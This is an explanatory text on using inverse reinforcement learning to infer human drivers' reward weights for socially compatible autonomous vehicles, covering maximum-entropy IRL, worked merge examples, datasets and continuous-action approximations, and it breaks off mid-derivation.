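# Inverse reinforcement learning of driver preferences for socially compatible autonomous vehicles, and its limits with several agents and continuous actions

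## Inferring a driver's goals from how they drive

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods infer what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of what it did. In research on autonomous vehicles, the agent is usually a human driver and the record is a few seconds of position and speed data. The methods produce a reward function, a formula that scores ways of driving, and assume that the driver favours those with high scores. A self-driving car can use this formula to plan its own driving, weighing speed against comfort and safety roughly as a person would, and to predict what the people nearby will do next.

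*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) uses merging onto a freeway as an example. A car on an entry ramp (the merging car) has to enter a lane where another car (the through car) is already travelling. It must do this before the ramp runs out, either ahead of the through car or behind it. Recordings of earlier drivers on such ramps, such as the NGSIM dataset, provide evidence of how much a typical driver cares about speed and about safety at that moment.

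### States, actions and rewards

The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next. In the merge, that means the position, heading and speed of both cars, and how much ramp is left. An *action* is what the driver controls, which here is steering and acceleration. A *trajectory* is a sequence of states and actions over a few seconds, such as a single merge. A *demonstration* is a recorded human trajectory used as evidence of what the driver wants. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each possible action, in every state, so it covers every merge the driver might face, including those that nobody recorded.

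Most work on driving builds the reward function from *features*, measurable properties such as squared acceleration or closeness to another car. Each feature $\phi_i$ gets a weight $w_i$, and the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ is the weighted sum

$$R(s,a) = w_1\phi_1(s,a) + \dots + w_k\phi_k(s,a).$$

Control engineers often write the same thing with the sign reversed and call it a cost function.

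A *Markov decision process* (MDP) puts these pieces together. It consists of the possible states, the possible actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, the reward function, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the present state and action are enough to fix those probabilities, with no need for the earlier history. The value of a policy $\pi$ from a starting state $s_0$ is the discounted reward it collects on average:

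$$V^{\pi}(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\Big].$$

The forward problem is to find the highest-value policy for a known reward. Reinforcement learning is one way to solve it, by trial and error. IRL starts from the behaviour and looks for the reward.

Suppose the merging driver can go ahead of the through car with no delay, but with 5 units of hard acceleration and 3 units of closeness. Dropping in behind means 4 units of delay, 1 of acceleration and 1 of closeness. The driver dislikes all three, with weights $w_d$, $w_a$ and $w_c$, so going ahead scores $-5w_a - 3w_c$ and dropping behind scores $-4w_d - w_a - w_c$. In the forward problem, the weights are known. If all three equal 1, the scores are −8 and −6, and the driver drops in behind. If delay matters three times as much, the scores are −8 and −14, and the driver goes ahead. In the inverse problem, we know that the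 driver went ahead but not the weights, and we can infer only that $2w_d \geq 2w_a + w_c$. Observing more merges, with different gaps and speeds, adds more inequalities and narrows the range of weights that fit.

### Why engineers do not simply choose the weights

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) admitted that they could not write down the reward weights for driving, although they drove competently. A driver balances following distance, speed, distance from the kerb and pedestrians, and how often to change lanes, but has never had to put numbers on these trade-offs. Arora and Doshi try a hand-made reward for the merge that gives +1 for an action that brings the two cars' speeds closer together and −1 for one that makes them differ more. This reward captures the need to match the traffic's speed, but it leaves out how far behind the through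 car to merge and how close the next car back will then be, and each omission means another round of tuning.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) provides the best evidence that hand-tuning goes wrong. It reviews 19 publications on training driving policies by reinforcement learning and examines 10 in detail. For 9 of the 10, scores could be computed for two outcomes, a drive that goes well until it ends in a crash halfway, and a car that never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine reward functions scored the crash higher. This can happen whenever the reward for covering distance outweighs the penalty for the collision.

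The other two also did poorly. Knox and colleagues calculated how often a car could crash before driving would score lower than staying parked under each reward function. Even under the strictest of the nine, driving scores higher for a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. One of the nine came from a racing video game, so road standards are the wrong test for it. Thirteen of the 19 publications also rewarded habits such as staying near the lane centre or not changing lanes, which are hints about how to drive rather than goals in themselves. A penalty on lane changes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically.

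All eight author teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had worked by trial and error, adjusting weights or features until the trained car drove acceptably. The resulting weights and features may suit only the situations the team tested. This matters because good driving depends on the region, the weather and the type of road (*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, 2024).

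These are research prototypes from 2021 and earlier, so the failure rate is weak evidence about vehicles now on the road, but it does show how poor people's intuition about the weights can be. IRL learns the weights from data instead, but in the standard version an engineer still chooses the features, and a feature missing from the list cannot receive a weight. Learned rewards can also fail the parked-car test, and Knox and colleagues recommend running their checks on these rewards too.

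### Copying actions instead

*Behavioural cloning* is a more direct way to use recordings of good driving. It uses supervised learning to train a model to output the action the human took in each recorded state. It doesn't require specifying a reward function or solving the forward problem.

Its best-known weakness is *covariate shift*, a mismatch between the situations in the training data and those the car meets when it drives itself. Suppose a cloned policy brakes slightly too late on the ramp. The car is now a little closer to the through car than any human demonstrator was, the training data has no examples of what to do there, and the policy's next error is likely to be larger. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard remedy, an algorithm called DAgger. The trained policy drives, an expert labels the states it reached with the right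 action, and the policy is retrained with those examples added to the data. The process then repeats. DAgger works, but it needs an expert to label the new states, which a fixed archive of freeway recordings does not provide.

Inferring a reward function is another way to handle states that no demonstrator visited, because the reward still ranks the options there. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of crossing a city quickly. A cloned policy learns to turn right at a particular junction, but this doesn't tell it what to do at a junction the expert never used. An IRL method might instead learn that the expert prefers roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, a preference that applies to any street. *A Survey of Imitation Learning* (2023) adds that reinforcement learning on the inferred reward trains a policy on the long-term consequences of its own actions, including its mistakes,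 so it can learn to recover from them.

Most IRL algorithms alternate between adjusting the reward and solving the forward problem again, which is slow when there are many states. The claim that rewards transfer well also depends on the reward being simpler than the behaviour it produces. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) offers a practical test based on whether the reward or the policy describes the task more compactly. For a four-legged robot choosing footholds, the reward is more compact, and it carries over to new terrain. Merging looks similar, since a few concerns about gaps, speed and comfort produce many different manoeuvres as traffic changes. For holding a lane on an empty road, cloning may well be good enough.

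### Ng and Russell, and the problem of too many answers

Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem in 1998, and Andrew Ng and Russell analysed it mathematically in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000). They first characterised every reward function under which a given policy is optimal, then derived three algorithms. Two assume the whole policy is known, with one representing the reward as a table of values and the other as a weighted sum of features. The third handles the more realistic case where only a finite set of trajectories has been observed.

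In every case they found what they called degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions fits the same behaviour. The set always includes the reward that is zero everywhere. If nothing matters to the driver, every way of merging is equally good, so whatever the driver did was optimal. In the invented merge above, setting all three weights to zero satisfies the inequality, and so does doubling any set of weights that already satisfies it. More recordings of the same driver do not rule out the zero reward, because it fits them all.

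Every IRL method therefore adds an assumption that does not come from the data. Ng and Russell used a heuristic that selects, from the rewards that fit, one that makes the observed policy outperform the alternatives by as much as possible. Later methods made other assumptions, notably the maximum-entropy model, in which a trajectory's probability grows exponentially with its reward. The same recordings can produce different reward weights under different assumptions.

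Abbeel and Ng (2004) applied inverse reinforcement learning to driving in a simple highway simulator. The car travelled at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic. It had five actions, which were to steer into one of three lanes or off the road to the left or right. Of the 15 features, five recorded which of these positions the car was in, and ten recorded the distance to the nearest car in its lane, divided into steps. One of them demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each, ranging from "nice", which avoided collisions and favoured the right lane, to "nasty", which hit as many cars as possible.

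The algorithm represents each policy $\pi$ by a list $\mu(\pi)$ of the average discounted total it accumulates of each feature. Because the reward is a weighted sum of features, the policy's value is $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$. If the weights are bounded in size, two policies with nearly the same $\mu$ have nearly the same value whatever the true weights are. So the algorithm finds weights under which the demonstrator's value exceeds that of every policy found so far by the widest margin, solves the forward problem with those weights to get a new policy, and repeats until the margin is negligible.

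The algorithm reproduced all five styles, as judged by eye. The "nice" demonstrator spent about 60% of the time in the right lane, and the learned policy did the same. The collision feature received a weight of −0.077 for the nice style and +0.234 for the nasty one. Abbeel and Ng stressed that their theory guarantees the performance of the learned policy but guarantees nothing about the weights, and the fifth style shows why that caution was needed. That demonstrator stayed in the middle lane for the whole two minutes and ignored other cars. The algorithm gave the left lane a weight of −0.28 and the right lane −0.51, although the driver never used either lane and so gave no evidence of preferring one to the other. The difference does no harm when the goal is to reproduce the drive, but it would be a mistake to read it as the driver's preference.

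### What "socially compatible" means

Learning a reward from people is attractive partly because people follow more than the law when they drive. *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes legal norms, the traffic rules, from social norms, the unwritten habits drivers use to negotiate. In congested traffic, the law forbids a merging car from hitting anyone, but it does not specify who should open a gap or how hard a driver may press for one. Drivers settle this by habit, mostly through small movements that other drivers know how to read. In this sense, driving is socially compatible when other road users can anticipate and accept it without undue risk, delay or forced reactions.

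A car can drive lawfully and safely and still delay or confuse other drivers. For example, a merging car may slow to a crawl on the ramp because its planner demands a very large gap. The through driver eases off to let it in, watches it do nothing, and speeds up again just as the merging car starts to go. Nobody has broken a rule and perhaps nobody gets hurt, but both cars have lost time, and the cars behind them have had to brake for no visible reason. Wang and colleagues mention two similar cases: a car that waits a full three seconds at a stop sign while others wonder why it does not move, and a car that wavers between yielding and passing. They give these as illustrations and do not report how often such things happen.

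Human-like driving is a different goal, since people tailgate and cut in, and a car that copied them faithfully would do the same. *Social Cohesion in Autonomous Driving* (2018) proposes that the car do what everyone around it is doing, even when they are all driving ten miles an hour over the limit. One good reason to do so is that when every driver leaves a lane, there is often an obstacle in it that the car's sensors have missed. But the car also copies the other drivers' bad habits. Wang and colleagues want vehicles to understand social norms, but say explicitly that they are not claiming vehicles should break traffic regulations to fit in.

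### The merge as a game

An MDP has a single decision-maker, so a model of the merging driver treats the through car as part of the environment and can represent its reactions only through the transition probabilities. In the failed merge above, though, each driver was trying to guess what the other would do. Game theory is the usual tool for modeling this. A *game* consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. The merge reduces to four combinations. In each cell of the table, the first number is the merging driver's payoff and the second is the through driver's. The values are invented.

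| | Through car yields | Through car keeps speed |
|---|---|---|
| **Merging car goes** | 3, 1 | −10, −10 |
| **Merging car waits** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of plans, one per driver, in which no driver can gain by changing only their own plan. "Go, yield" is one. If the merging driver waited instead, their payoff would fall from 3 to 0, and if the through driver kept speed, theirs would fall from 1 to −10. "Wait, keep speed" is another, for the same reason. The over-cautious car produces the bottom-left cell, where both drivers defer and get nothing. That cell is not an equilibrium, since either driver would do better by going ahead.

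The payoffs alone do not determine which of the two equilibria will occur. In a third equilibrium, the merging driver goes with probability 3/14 and the through driver yields with probability 11/14. Both drivers then hesitate in about 62% of encounters, and nearly 5% end in the −10 cell.

A *leader-follower game*, also called a Stackelberg game, removes the tie by giving one driver the first move. The leader commits to an action, anticipating how the follower will respond after seeing it. If the merging driver leads by visibly accelerating into the gap, the through driver's best response is to yield, so the merging driver gets 3 and the through driver gets 1. If the through driver leads by holding speed, the merging driver waits and the payoffs are reversed. Either driver gets two more points by leading than by following, so the predicted merge depends as much on which driver the modeller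 chooses as leader as on the payoffs.

Real merges unfold over several seconds, with both drivers adjusting as they go. A *Markov game* can model this interaction. Wang and colleagues describe it as a multiplayer extension of the MDP. The next state depends on everyone's actions together, and each driver has a separate reward function.

The through driver in the table places no weight on the other car's convenience. The driver yields once the merging car has committed itself because yielding is better than a collision. With the same payoffs, the driver would have kept speed if the merging car had hung back. An observer who saw a recording of the driver yielding might attribute it to courtesy and wrongly infer that the driver's reward includes a positive weight on the other car's convenience.

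## From recorded trajectories to reward weights

An inequality such as $2w_d \geq 2w_a + w_c$ assumes that the driver never makes a mistake. Suppose the same driver meets the same merge twice, going ahead of the through car the first time and dropping in behind it the second. The second merge gives the reverse inequality, so only weights that score the two manoeuvres equally satisfy both inequalities. After a few more inconsistent merges, the zero reward may be the only one that satisfies them all. Real drivers are inconsistent, so much of the research on driving uses a probabilistic model instead. In this model, a driver usually picks manoeuvres with high rewards but sometimes picks others, and the fitted weights are those that make the recorded choices most probable.

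### The maximum-entropy model

The engineer first chooses the features and totals each one over a trajectory $\xi$, giving a list of numbers $\phi(\xi)$. The reward is again a weighted sum of these totals, $R(\xi) = w \cdot \phi(\xi)$, although drivers' real concerns may not combine so simply. The engineer must then specify how a trajectory's reward determines its probability.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept Abbeel and Ng's requirement that the learned behaviour have the same average feature totals as the demonstrations. Many probability distributions over trajectories meet this requirement, and some favour one trajectory over another without any basis in the features. Ziebart and colleagues chose the distribution with the highest entropy, $-\sum_\xi P(\xi)\log P(\xi)$, which measures how evenly the probability is spread.

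Finding it is a standard exercise in constrained maximisation. Attach a multiplier $w_i$ to the requirement that feature $i$ match its observed average, and another multiplier $\mu$ to the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to each $P(\xi)$ to zero gives

$$-\log P(\xi) - 1 + w\cdot\phi(\xi) + \mu = 0,$$

so $P(\xi)$ is proportional to $e^{w\cdot\phi(\xi)}$. The multipliers turn out to be the reward weights. Nothing in this derivation comes from psychology. The exponential follows from matching the features and assuming as little as possible beyond that.

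Papers on driving often add a constant $\beta$, which is discussed below:

$$P(\xi) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\xi)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{\xi'} e^{\beta R(\xi')}.$$

$Z$ is the sum of the exponentiated rewards of every trajectory the driver could have taken, or the integral when steering and acceleration are continuous. At $\beta = 1$, one extra unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as probable. Under this model, the zero reward, Ng and Russell's degenerate answer, makes all trajectories equally probable, so it is ruled out by its poor fit whenever drivers show a preference.

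For $M$ demonstrations, the average log-likelihood is

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big[\beta\, w\cdot\phi(\xi_i) - \log Z_i\big].$$

Differentiating the first term gives $\beta\phi(\xi_i)$. Differentiating $\log Z_i$ gives $\beta$ times the average of $\phi$ over all the possible trajectories, each counted according to its probability under the model. The gradient is therefore

$$\nabla L = \frac{\beta}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big(\phi(\xi_i) - \mathbb{E}[\phi]\big),$$

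or the observed feature values minus those the model expects. If the recorded drivers brake less hard than the model expects, the weight on hard braking becomes more negative and the model predicts less of it. The process repeats until observed and expected values agree. The log-likelihood is concave, so there are no false peaks to get stuck on, but a step that is too large can still overshoot. Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti (2025), in *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations*, propose a way of choosing the step size that keeps the learned feature values close to the demonstrated ones.

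### A worked merge

Suppose a driver on the ramp has three candidate merges. The invented features run from 0 to 1, where 1 is worst. Every weight starts at −1, and $\beta = 1$.

| | Speed deviation | Squared acceleration | Closeness | Reward | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | −1.20 | 0.32 |
| Slip in behind | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Stop and wait | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.05 | −1.45 | 0.25 |

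Exponentiating the rewards gives 0.301, 0.407 and 0.235, and dividing each by their sum, 0.942, gives the probabilities. Weighting the three rows by these probabilities gives the expected features: 0.43 for speed deviation, 0.45 for squared acceleration and 0.26 for closeness. In the recording, the driver slipped in behind, with features 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. Subtracting the expected features from these gives a gradient of about (−0.03, −0.15, −0.06), so the penalty on acceleration grows most. Adding the whole gradient to the weights raises the probability of slipping in behind from 0.431 to 0.442.

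If this is the only demonstration, the weight on acceleration keeps falling towards minus infinity, because slipping in behind has the lowest acceleration of the three options and a larger penalty on acceleration always makes the recorded choice more probable. Ziebart and colleagues used an optimisation method that limits how large the weights grow, and many others add an explicit penalty on large weights.

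More recordings of the same merge solve that problem, but different sets of weights can still fit them equally well. Suppose that in ten such merges the driver goes ahead three times, pulls in behind six times and waits once. Weights of (−1.9, −4.2, 0) and (−2.9, −3.2, −2) both reproduce those frequencies, but the first set describes a driver who doesn't mind being close to other cars, and the second describes one who minds a good deal. Telling them apart takes recordings of merges with different gaps and speeds, where the two sets make different predictions.

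*Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2022) applies the same calculation to real driving. One module generates a finite set of candidate trajectories and predicts how other road users would react to each. Maximum-entropy IRL then finds the weights for speed, comfort, traffic rules and safety that make the human driver's trajectory as probable as possible.

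### What beta measures

With the weights in the table kept at −1, the three merges are equally likely when $\beta$ is 0, and the probability of slipping in behind rises to 78% when $\beta$ is 5. As $\beta$ grows without limit, the probability that the driver takes the best option approaches 1. *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2020) accordingly describes $\beta$ as a measure of how close the demonstrators are to being perfect optimisers.

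$\beta$ is then set to 1, which loses no generality because $\beta$ and the weights enter the formula only as a product. A driver with $\beta = 5$ and weights of −1 behaves the same as one with $\beta = 1$ and weights of −5. We therefore cannot tell from the data whether a driver cares a lot but chooses erratically or cares little but chooses carefully. Only the ratios between weights can be read as trade-offs.

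Economists use the same formula but explain the randomness differently. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares the two fields. In the economists' account, the person always takes the best option, but the analyst sees only part of what makes it best. The unseen part acts as a random shock to the reward, and shocks that follow an extreme value distribution produce the same probabilities. For example, a driver who stopped and waited may have seen a motorcycle that the camera missed. On this reading, a low $\beta$ is a sign of missing data. Both accounts give the same likelihood, but the difference matters to a vehicle designer, because it would make sense to remove a driver's mistakes from a planner but not a driver's reasons.

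Differences between drivers can also look like randomness when one model is fitted to all of them. Wu and colleagues assume one reward function for everybody in the dataset and acknowledge that the result is an average. If half the drivers always go ahead and half always slip in behind, the fitted model gives each driver an even chance of doing either. *Expressing Diverse Human Driving Behavior with Probabilistic Rewards and Online Inference* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2020) therefore learns a distribution of cost functions, and the driving styles it produced matched those that participants in its user study recognised. Huang, Lv and Wu (2020) instead fitted a separate reward function to each driver, which avoids the averaging but leaves much less data for estimating each set of weights.

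### Learning routes from taxi drivers

Ziebart and colleagues tested their model on route choice. They collected GPS data from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles, and divided it into about 13,000 trips. They discarded roughly 30% of the trips as too short, too circular or too noisy, trained on a fifth of the rest, and kept 7,403 for testing.

Their road network had more than 300,000 road segments as states and 900,000 transitions between segments as actions. They described each route with 22 features, including its mileage by road type, speed level and number of lanes, and the number of turns of each kind. The destination varied from trip to trip, but they assumed the weights stayed the same.

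$Z$ is hard to compute because it sums over every possible route. If there are three ways to continue from each segment on average, there are about 3.5 billion routes of 20 steps and about $10^{19}$ routes of 40 steps. That is too many to list, but many routes share the same later stretches, so dynamic programming computes each shared stretch once and reuses the result.

It works because the reward of a route is a sum over its segments, so the exponentiated reward is a product. For a segment $s$ with reward $r(s)$, the total over all routes from $s$ to the destination is

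$$Z(s) = e^{r(s)}\sum_{s'} Z(s'),$$

where $s'$ runs over the segments that can come next. The algorithm starts at the destination and works backwards, so it already has the totals on the right when it needs them. Each next segment's share of the sum is the probability that the driver turns into it. A forward pass then starts at the origin and uses these turning probabilities to work out how often the model expects the driver to use each segment. Multiplying those frequencies by the segments' features and adding up gives the expected features for the gradient. One sweep handles each of the 900,000 transitions once, so 40 steps take about 36 million small calculations in each direction. For extra speed, Ziebart and colleagues also restricted training to a fixed set of reasonably good routes.

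This recursion is exact when each action has only one possible outcome, as turning at a junction does. When outcomes are random, Ziebart and colleagues need an approximation that assumes the randomness has only a limited effect on what the driver does.

The table shows how well each method predicted the withheld trips, given their origin and destination. The maximum-margin method searches for weights that give the recorded route a higher reward than any other route, by a margin. The action-based model assigns a probability to each turn separately, based on the best route available after it.

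| Method | Average share of distance predicted | Trips at least 90% predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Action-based, most likely route | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Action-based, cheapest route | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The maximum-entropy model beat its best rival by only about one percentage point of distance, although Ziebart and colleagues found the difference statistically significant. But it gave the routes that drivers took nearly three times the probability that the action-based model did, on a geometric average.

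Ziebart and colleagues illustrate this with three equally good routes from A to B. One is a direct road, and the other two begin on the same road and then fork. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. The action-based model splits the probability evenly at the first junction, so the direct road gets half and the other two routes get a quarter each, though a driver has no reason to prefer the direct road.

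Counting whole trajectories works well on a road map, where each route is a real alternative, but less well for merges, where a computer program generates the candidates. In the worked example, if the program lists two nearly identical versions of "go ahead", the probability of going ahead rises from 32% to 48%, even though the driver's preferences have not changed.

Rawat and Rust describe a 2024 project at Google Maps that applied the approach on a much larger scale. It fitted 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24%. They believe it is the largest published real-world use of IRL. Ziebart and colleagues also wanted to add influences such as weather and time of day. *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, a companion paper by Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, models preferences that depend on context.

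### Choosing and testing features

In a merge, the features have to describe a few seconds of motion. Wu and colleagues used four for a car driving freely through a roundabout: squared deviation from the speed limit, squared acceleration along the road, squared sideways acceleration, and squared jerk (jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes). For a car entering while another was already in the roundabout, they added two more. One is large when the cars will come close within the next second if both hold their speed. The other is large when both cars will be about equally far from the point where their paths cross.

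These features have different units, so Wu and colleagues divided each by its largest value in the dataset. They trained on 80 trajectories of free driving and 150 pairs of interacting cars. The weights below are relative to the weight on acceleration along the road.

| Feature | Driving freely | Entering with another car present |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration along the road | 1 | 1 |
| Jerk | 0.363 | 0.007 |
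| Deviation from speed limit | 0.14 | 0.102 |
| Sideways acceleration | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Closeness within the next second | – | 0.007 |
| Similar distance to the crossing point | – | 0.022 |

For drivers entering a roundabout, the fitted weight on smooth acceleration is about 45 times the weight on reaching the crossing point at the same time as another car, but the fitting procedure explains this gap better than drivers' preferences do. Wu and colleagues generated only collision-free paths as alternatives to the human's drive, so the fit had few dangerous options to penalise. The closeness feature also decays exponentially with distance. If that distance is in metres, the feature shrinks twentyfold between 2 and 5 metres, and only the closest encounters affect its weight. The weight on sideways acceleration may be low for a similar reason, since every candidate path has to follow much the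 same curve.

Naumann, Sun and colleagues (2020) studied the choice of features directly in *Analyzing the Suitability of Cost Functions*. They first compared the cost functions in earlier work, all of which penalised harsh acceleration and uncomfortable cornering and included some term for making progress. Without the progress term, a stationary car has no cost, which is the parked-car problem that Knox and colleagues found in hand-made rewards.

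Naumann and colleagues then fitted weights to recordings of three situations: driving within a lane, turning right and stopping. Acceleration along the road outweighed jerk in all three, as it did for Wu and colleagues, but the other weights differed greatly between situations. In right turns, the weight on staying near the lane's centreline was very large. Naumann and colleagues doubt that drivers care more about the centreline when they turn. Going straight on would have meant less acceleration, and the centreline was the only feature that could favour turning, so it needed a large weight to reproduce the turn. The drivers presumably turned because their destination lay to the right.

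Where a recording is cut can distort the weights in a similar way. If a clip ends before the car reaches a stop sign, the driver seems to brake for no reason, and the fitted weights may penalize speed as if the driver disliked it. Naumann and colleagues recommend ending each clip when the driver has nothing left to correct, such as when cruising steadily at the desired speed, so that the last state has zero cost whatever the weights are. This works only with cost functions that can reach zero.

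Some features come from existing traffic models. *Probabilistic Prediction of Interactive Driving Behavior via Hierarchical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) bases one feature on the intelligent driver model, a standard formula for how a car follows the one ahead. Another feature represents the driver's short-term goal, which depends on an earlier discrete decision. This handles the right-turn problem more directly, because the model can represent the goal itself instead of treating it as a preference for the centreline.

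Researchers usually test a new feature by fitting the weights with and without it and comparing the results. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) tests a courtesy feature this way. An extra feature can't worsen the best fit to the training data, because its weight can be set to zero, so the comparison is informative only on drives that weren't used to fit the weights.

Wu and colleagues compared two versions of their method on interacting cars in the test set, and which version did better depended on the measure. One predicted positions slightly better, with an average error of 6.7 centimetres against 7.2, but gave the recorded trajectories a lower likelihood. Likelihood is probably the more useful measure for a car that has to prepare for several things a nearby car might do, because it also gives a model credit for assigning some probability to less common manoeuvres.

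A good fit to recordings is only the first test a driver model should pass. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) argues that researchers should check a model against natural human driving before they build a vehicle controller on it, since a controller acting on false predictions can be annoying or unsafe. It finds that mainstream practice omits this check and relies on demonstrations in simulated traffic.

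### What the recordings contain

Most of these recordings come from cameras above the road. For the Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM) dataset, researchers mounted video cameras on buildings beside American highways. For *The highD Dataset* (2018), Krajewski, Bock and colleagues used a drone to film German motorways at six locations, recording 16.5 hours of traffic with 110,000 vehicles and 5,600 complete lane changes. According to *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021), the sites were around Cologne and each covered a little over 400 metres of road. Drivers could not notice the drone, but they might have driven differently around a test car with conspicuous sensors on its roof.

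At 100 km/h, a car crosses highD's 400 metres of road in about 14 seconds, and the dataset has only about one complete lane change for every 20 vehicles. Most of the data therefore shows cars following one another at speed. *The ConScenD Dataset* notes a shortage of slow traffic, where drivers have to negotiate most. *INTERACTION Dataset* (2019) was designed to fill this gap with merges, roundabouts and intersections in several countries, filmed from drones and fixed cameras. Its maps mark the lanes and traffic rules. Wu and colleagues and Naumann and colleagues both used it.

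Video gives positions, and software has to calculate speed and acceleration from them, which magnifies small errors. With ten frames a second, a 10-centimetre error in one frame produces a false acceleration of 20 m/s² in that frame, about twice the deceleration of an emergency stop. Researchers therefore smooth the trajectories before computing any features. Too little smoothing makes a calm driver look jerky, and too much hides real braking, so the weights on acceleration and jerk depend partly on the amount of smoothing.

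None of the three datasets records where drivers are looking, whether they are indicating, or what they intend to do. If the through driver eases off after seeing the merging car's indicator, the recording shows only a car slowing down near another car, and the fit has to attribute this to a feature it can measure, probably closeness. The view from above can also include things the driver couldn't see. A gap that is obvious from a drone may be hidden from a driver waiting behind a lorry, but the model will treat the driver as having seen the gap and rejected it.

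In the economists' version of the model, such hidden influences are part of the random shock. This barely distorts the ratios between weights if the influences are unrelated to the measured features. But indicators matter most when cars are close together, so leaving them out is likely to bias the weight on closeness.

Researchers can infer some intentions from a recorded drive because they know how it ended. Wu and colleagues compared each recorded drive only with alternatives that began and ended the same way, so their model did not have to account for the driver's destination as a preference. An autonomous car on the road, however, has to predict a nearby driver's next move without knowing where that driver will end up.

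## Handling continuous steering and acceleration

Ziebart and colleagues could compute $Z$ exactly because a road map has a finite number of segments and turns. Steering and acceleration vary continuously, so $Z$ becomes an integral over infinitely many trajectories. The obvious way to get a finite sum again is to divide position, heading and speed into cells and treat each combination as a state.

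### Why a grid fails

Describing one car takes at least four state variables: two for position, one for heading and one for speed. If each variable is divided into 50 cells, one car has $50^4$, or 6.25 million, states, and two cars have $50^8$, or about $4 \times 10^{13}$. If the merging driver can choose among 25 combinations of steering and acceleration, one backward step of dynamic programming has to cover about $10^{15}$ transitions. A computer that handled a billion transitions per second would need 11 days for that step, and a five-second merge has 50 steps at ten per second. The calculation has to be repeated each time the reward weights change.

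Fifty cells are also too few. If speeds range from 0 to 25 m/s, each speed cell is 0.5 m/s wide. A car that accelerates steadily at 1 m/s² gains 0.1 m/s per step, so it stays in one cell for four steps and moves to the next on the fifth. Its acceleration on the grid is therefore zero for four steps, then 5 m/s² for one. The average is right, but the mean squared acceleration is 5 instead of 1, and jerk, which should be zero, swings between +50 and −50 m/s³. Weights fitted to these features would mostly reflect the grid's spacing. Halving the width of every cell reduces the distortion but multiplies the number of states by 16 for one car and 256 for two. Jerk also depends on the previous acceleration, so computing it exactly requires a fifth variable per car.

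In *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, Levine and Koltun (2012) tested a grid version of the maximum-entropy method on a simulated robot arm. The method could handle an arm with two links, which has four state variables, like a single car, although the grid cells introduced some error. The grid was intractable for an arm with three links.

Some studies restrict the driver to a few actions instead. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) uses data from 47 people who overtook cars on a simulated three-lane road. The task has five actions: move left, move right, speed up, slow down or do nothing. These may be enough to study overtaking decisions, but "slow down" covers both light braking and a hard stop, and the difference matters to passengers and following drivers. *SocialTraj* (2025), which predicts how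 vehicles will move, lists two obstacles to using IRL in real traffic: continuous, high-dimensional states and actions, and interaction patterns that change over time.

Without a grid, five seconds of driving consist of 50 steering values and 50 accelerations. If $u$ is the list of all 100 numbers and $\beta = 1$, the normalising integral is

$$Z = \int e^{R(\tilde u)}\, d\tilde u,$$

where $\tilde u$ runs over every possible list. This has a closed form for a few special rewards, mainly quadratic ones with linear dynamics. Driving rewards are rarely that simple. A car's position depends on sines and cosines of its heading, and features for closeness often decay exponentially with distance. Numerical integration doesn't help either, because trying just ten values of each number would take $10^{100}$ evaluations.

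### The Laplace approximation

Levine and Koltun avoid the full integral by looking only at the neighbourhood of the recorded drive. For a nearby list of actions $u + \delta$, a second-order Taylor expansion gives

$$R(u+\delta) \approx R(u) + g^{T}\delta - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{T}A\,\delta.$$

The gradient $g$ lists how fast the reward changes with each action. The matrix $A$ is minus the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, and it describes how sharply the reward curves downwards. Completing the square turns the part that depends on $\delta$ into

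$$g^{T}\delta - \tfrac{1}{2}\delta^{T}A\delta = \tfrac{1}{2}g^{T}A^{-1}g - \tfrac{1}{2}(\delta - A^{-1}g)^{T}A\,(\delta - A^{-1}g).$$

The exponential of the last term is a bell curve in $d$ dimensions, where $d$ is the number of actions. Its integral is the standard Gaussian one, $(2\pi)^{d/2}|A|^{-1/2}$, provided the reward curves downwards in every direction. So

$$Z \approx e^{R(u)}\, e^{\frac{1}{2}g^{T}A^{-1}g}\,(2\pi)^{d/2}\,|A|^{-1/2},$$

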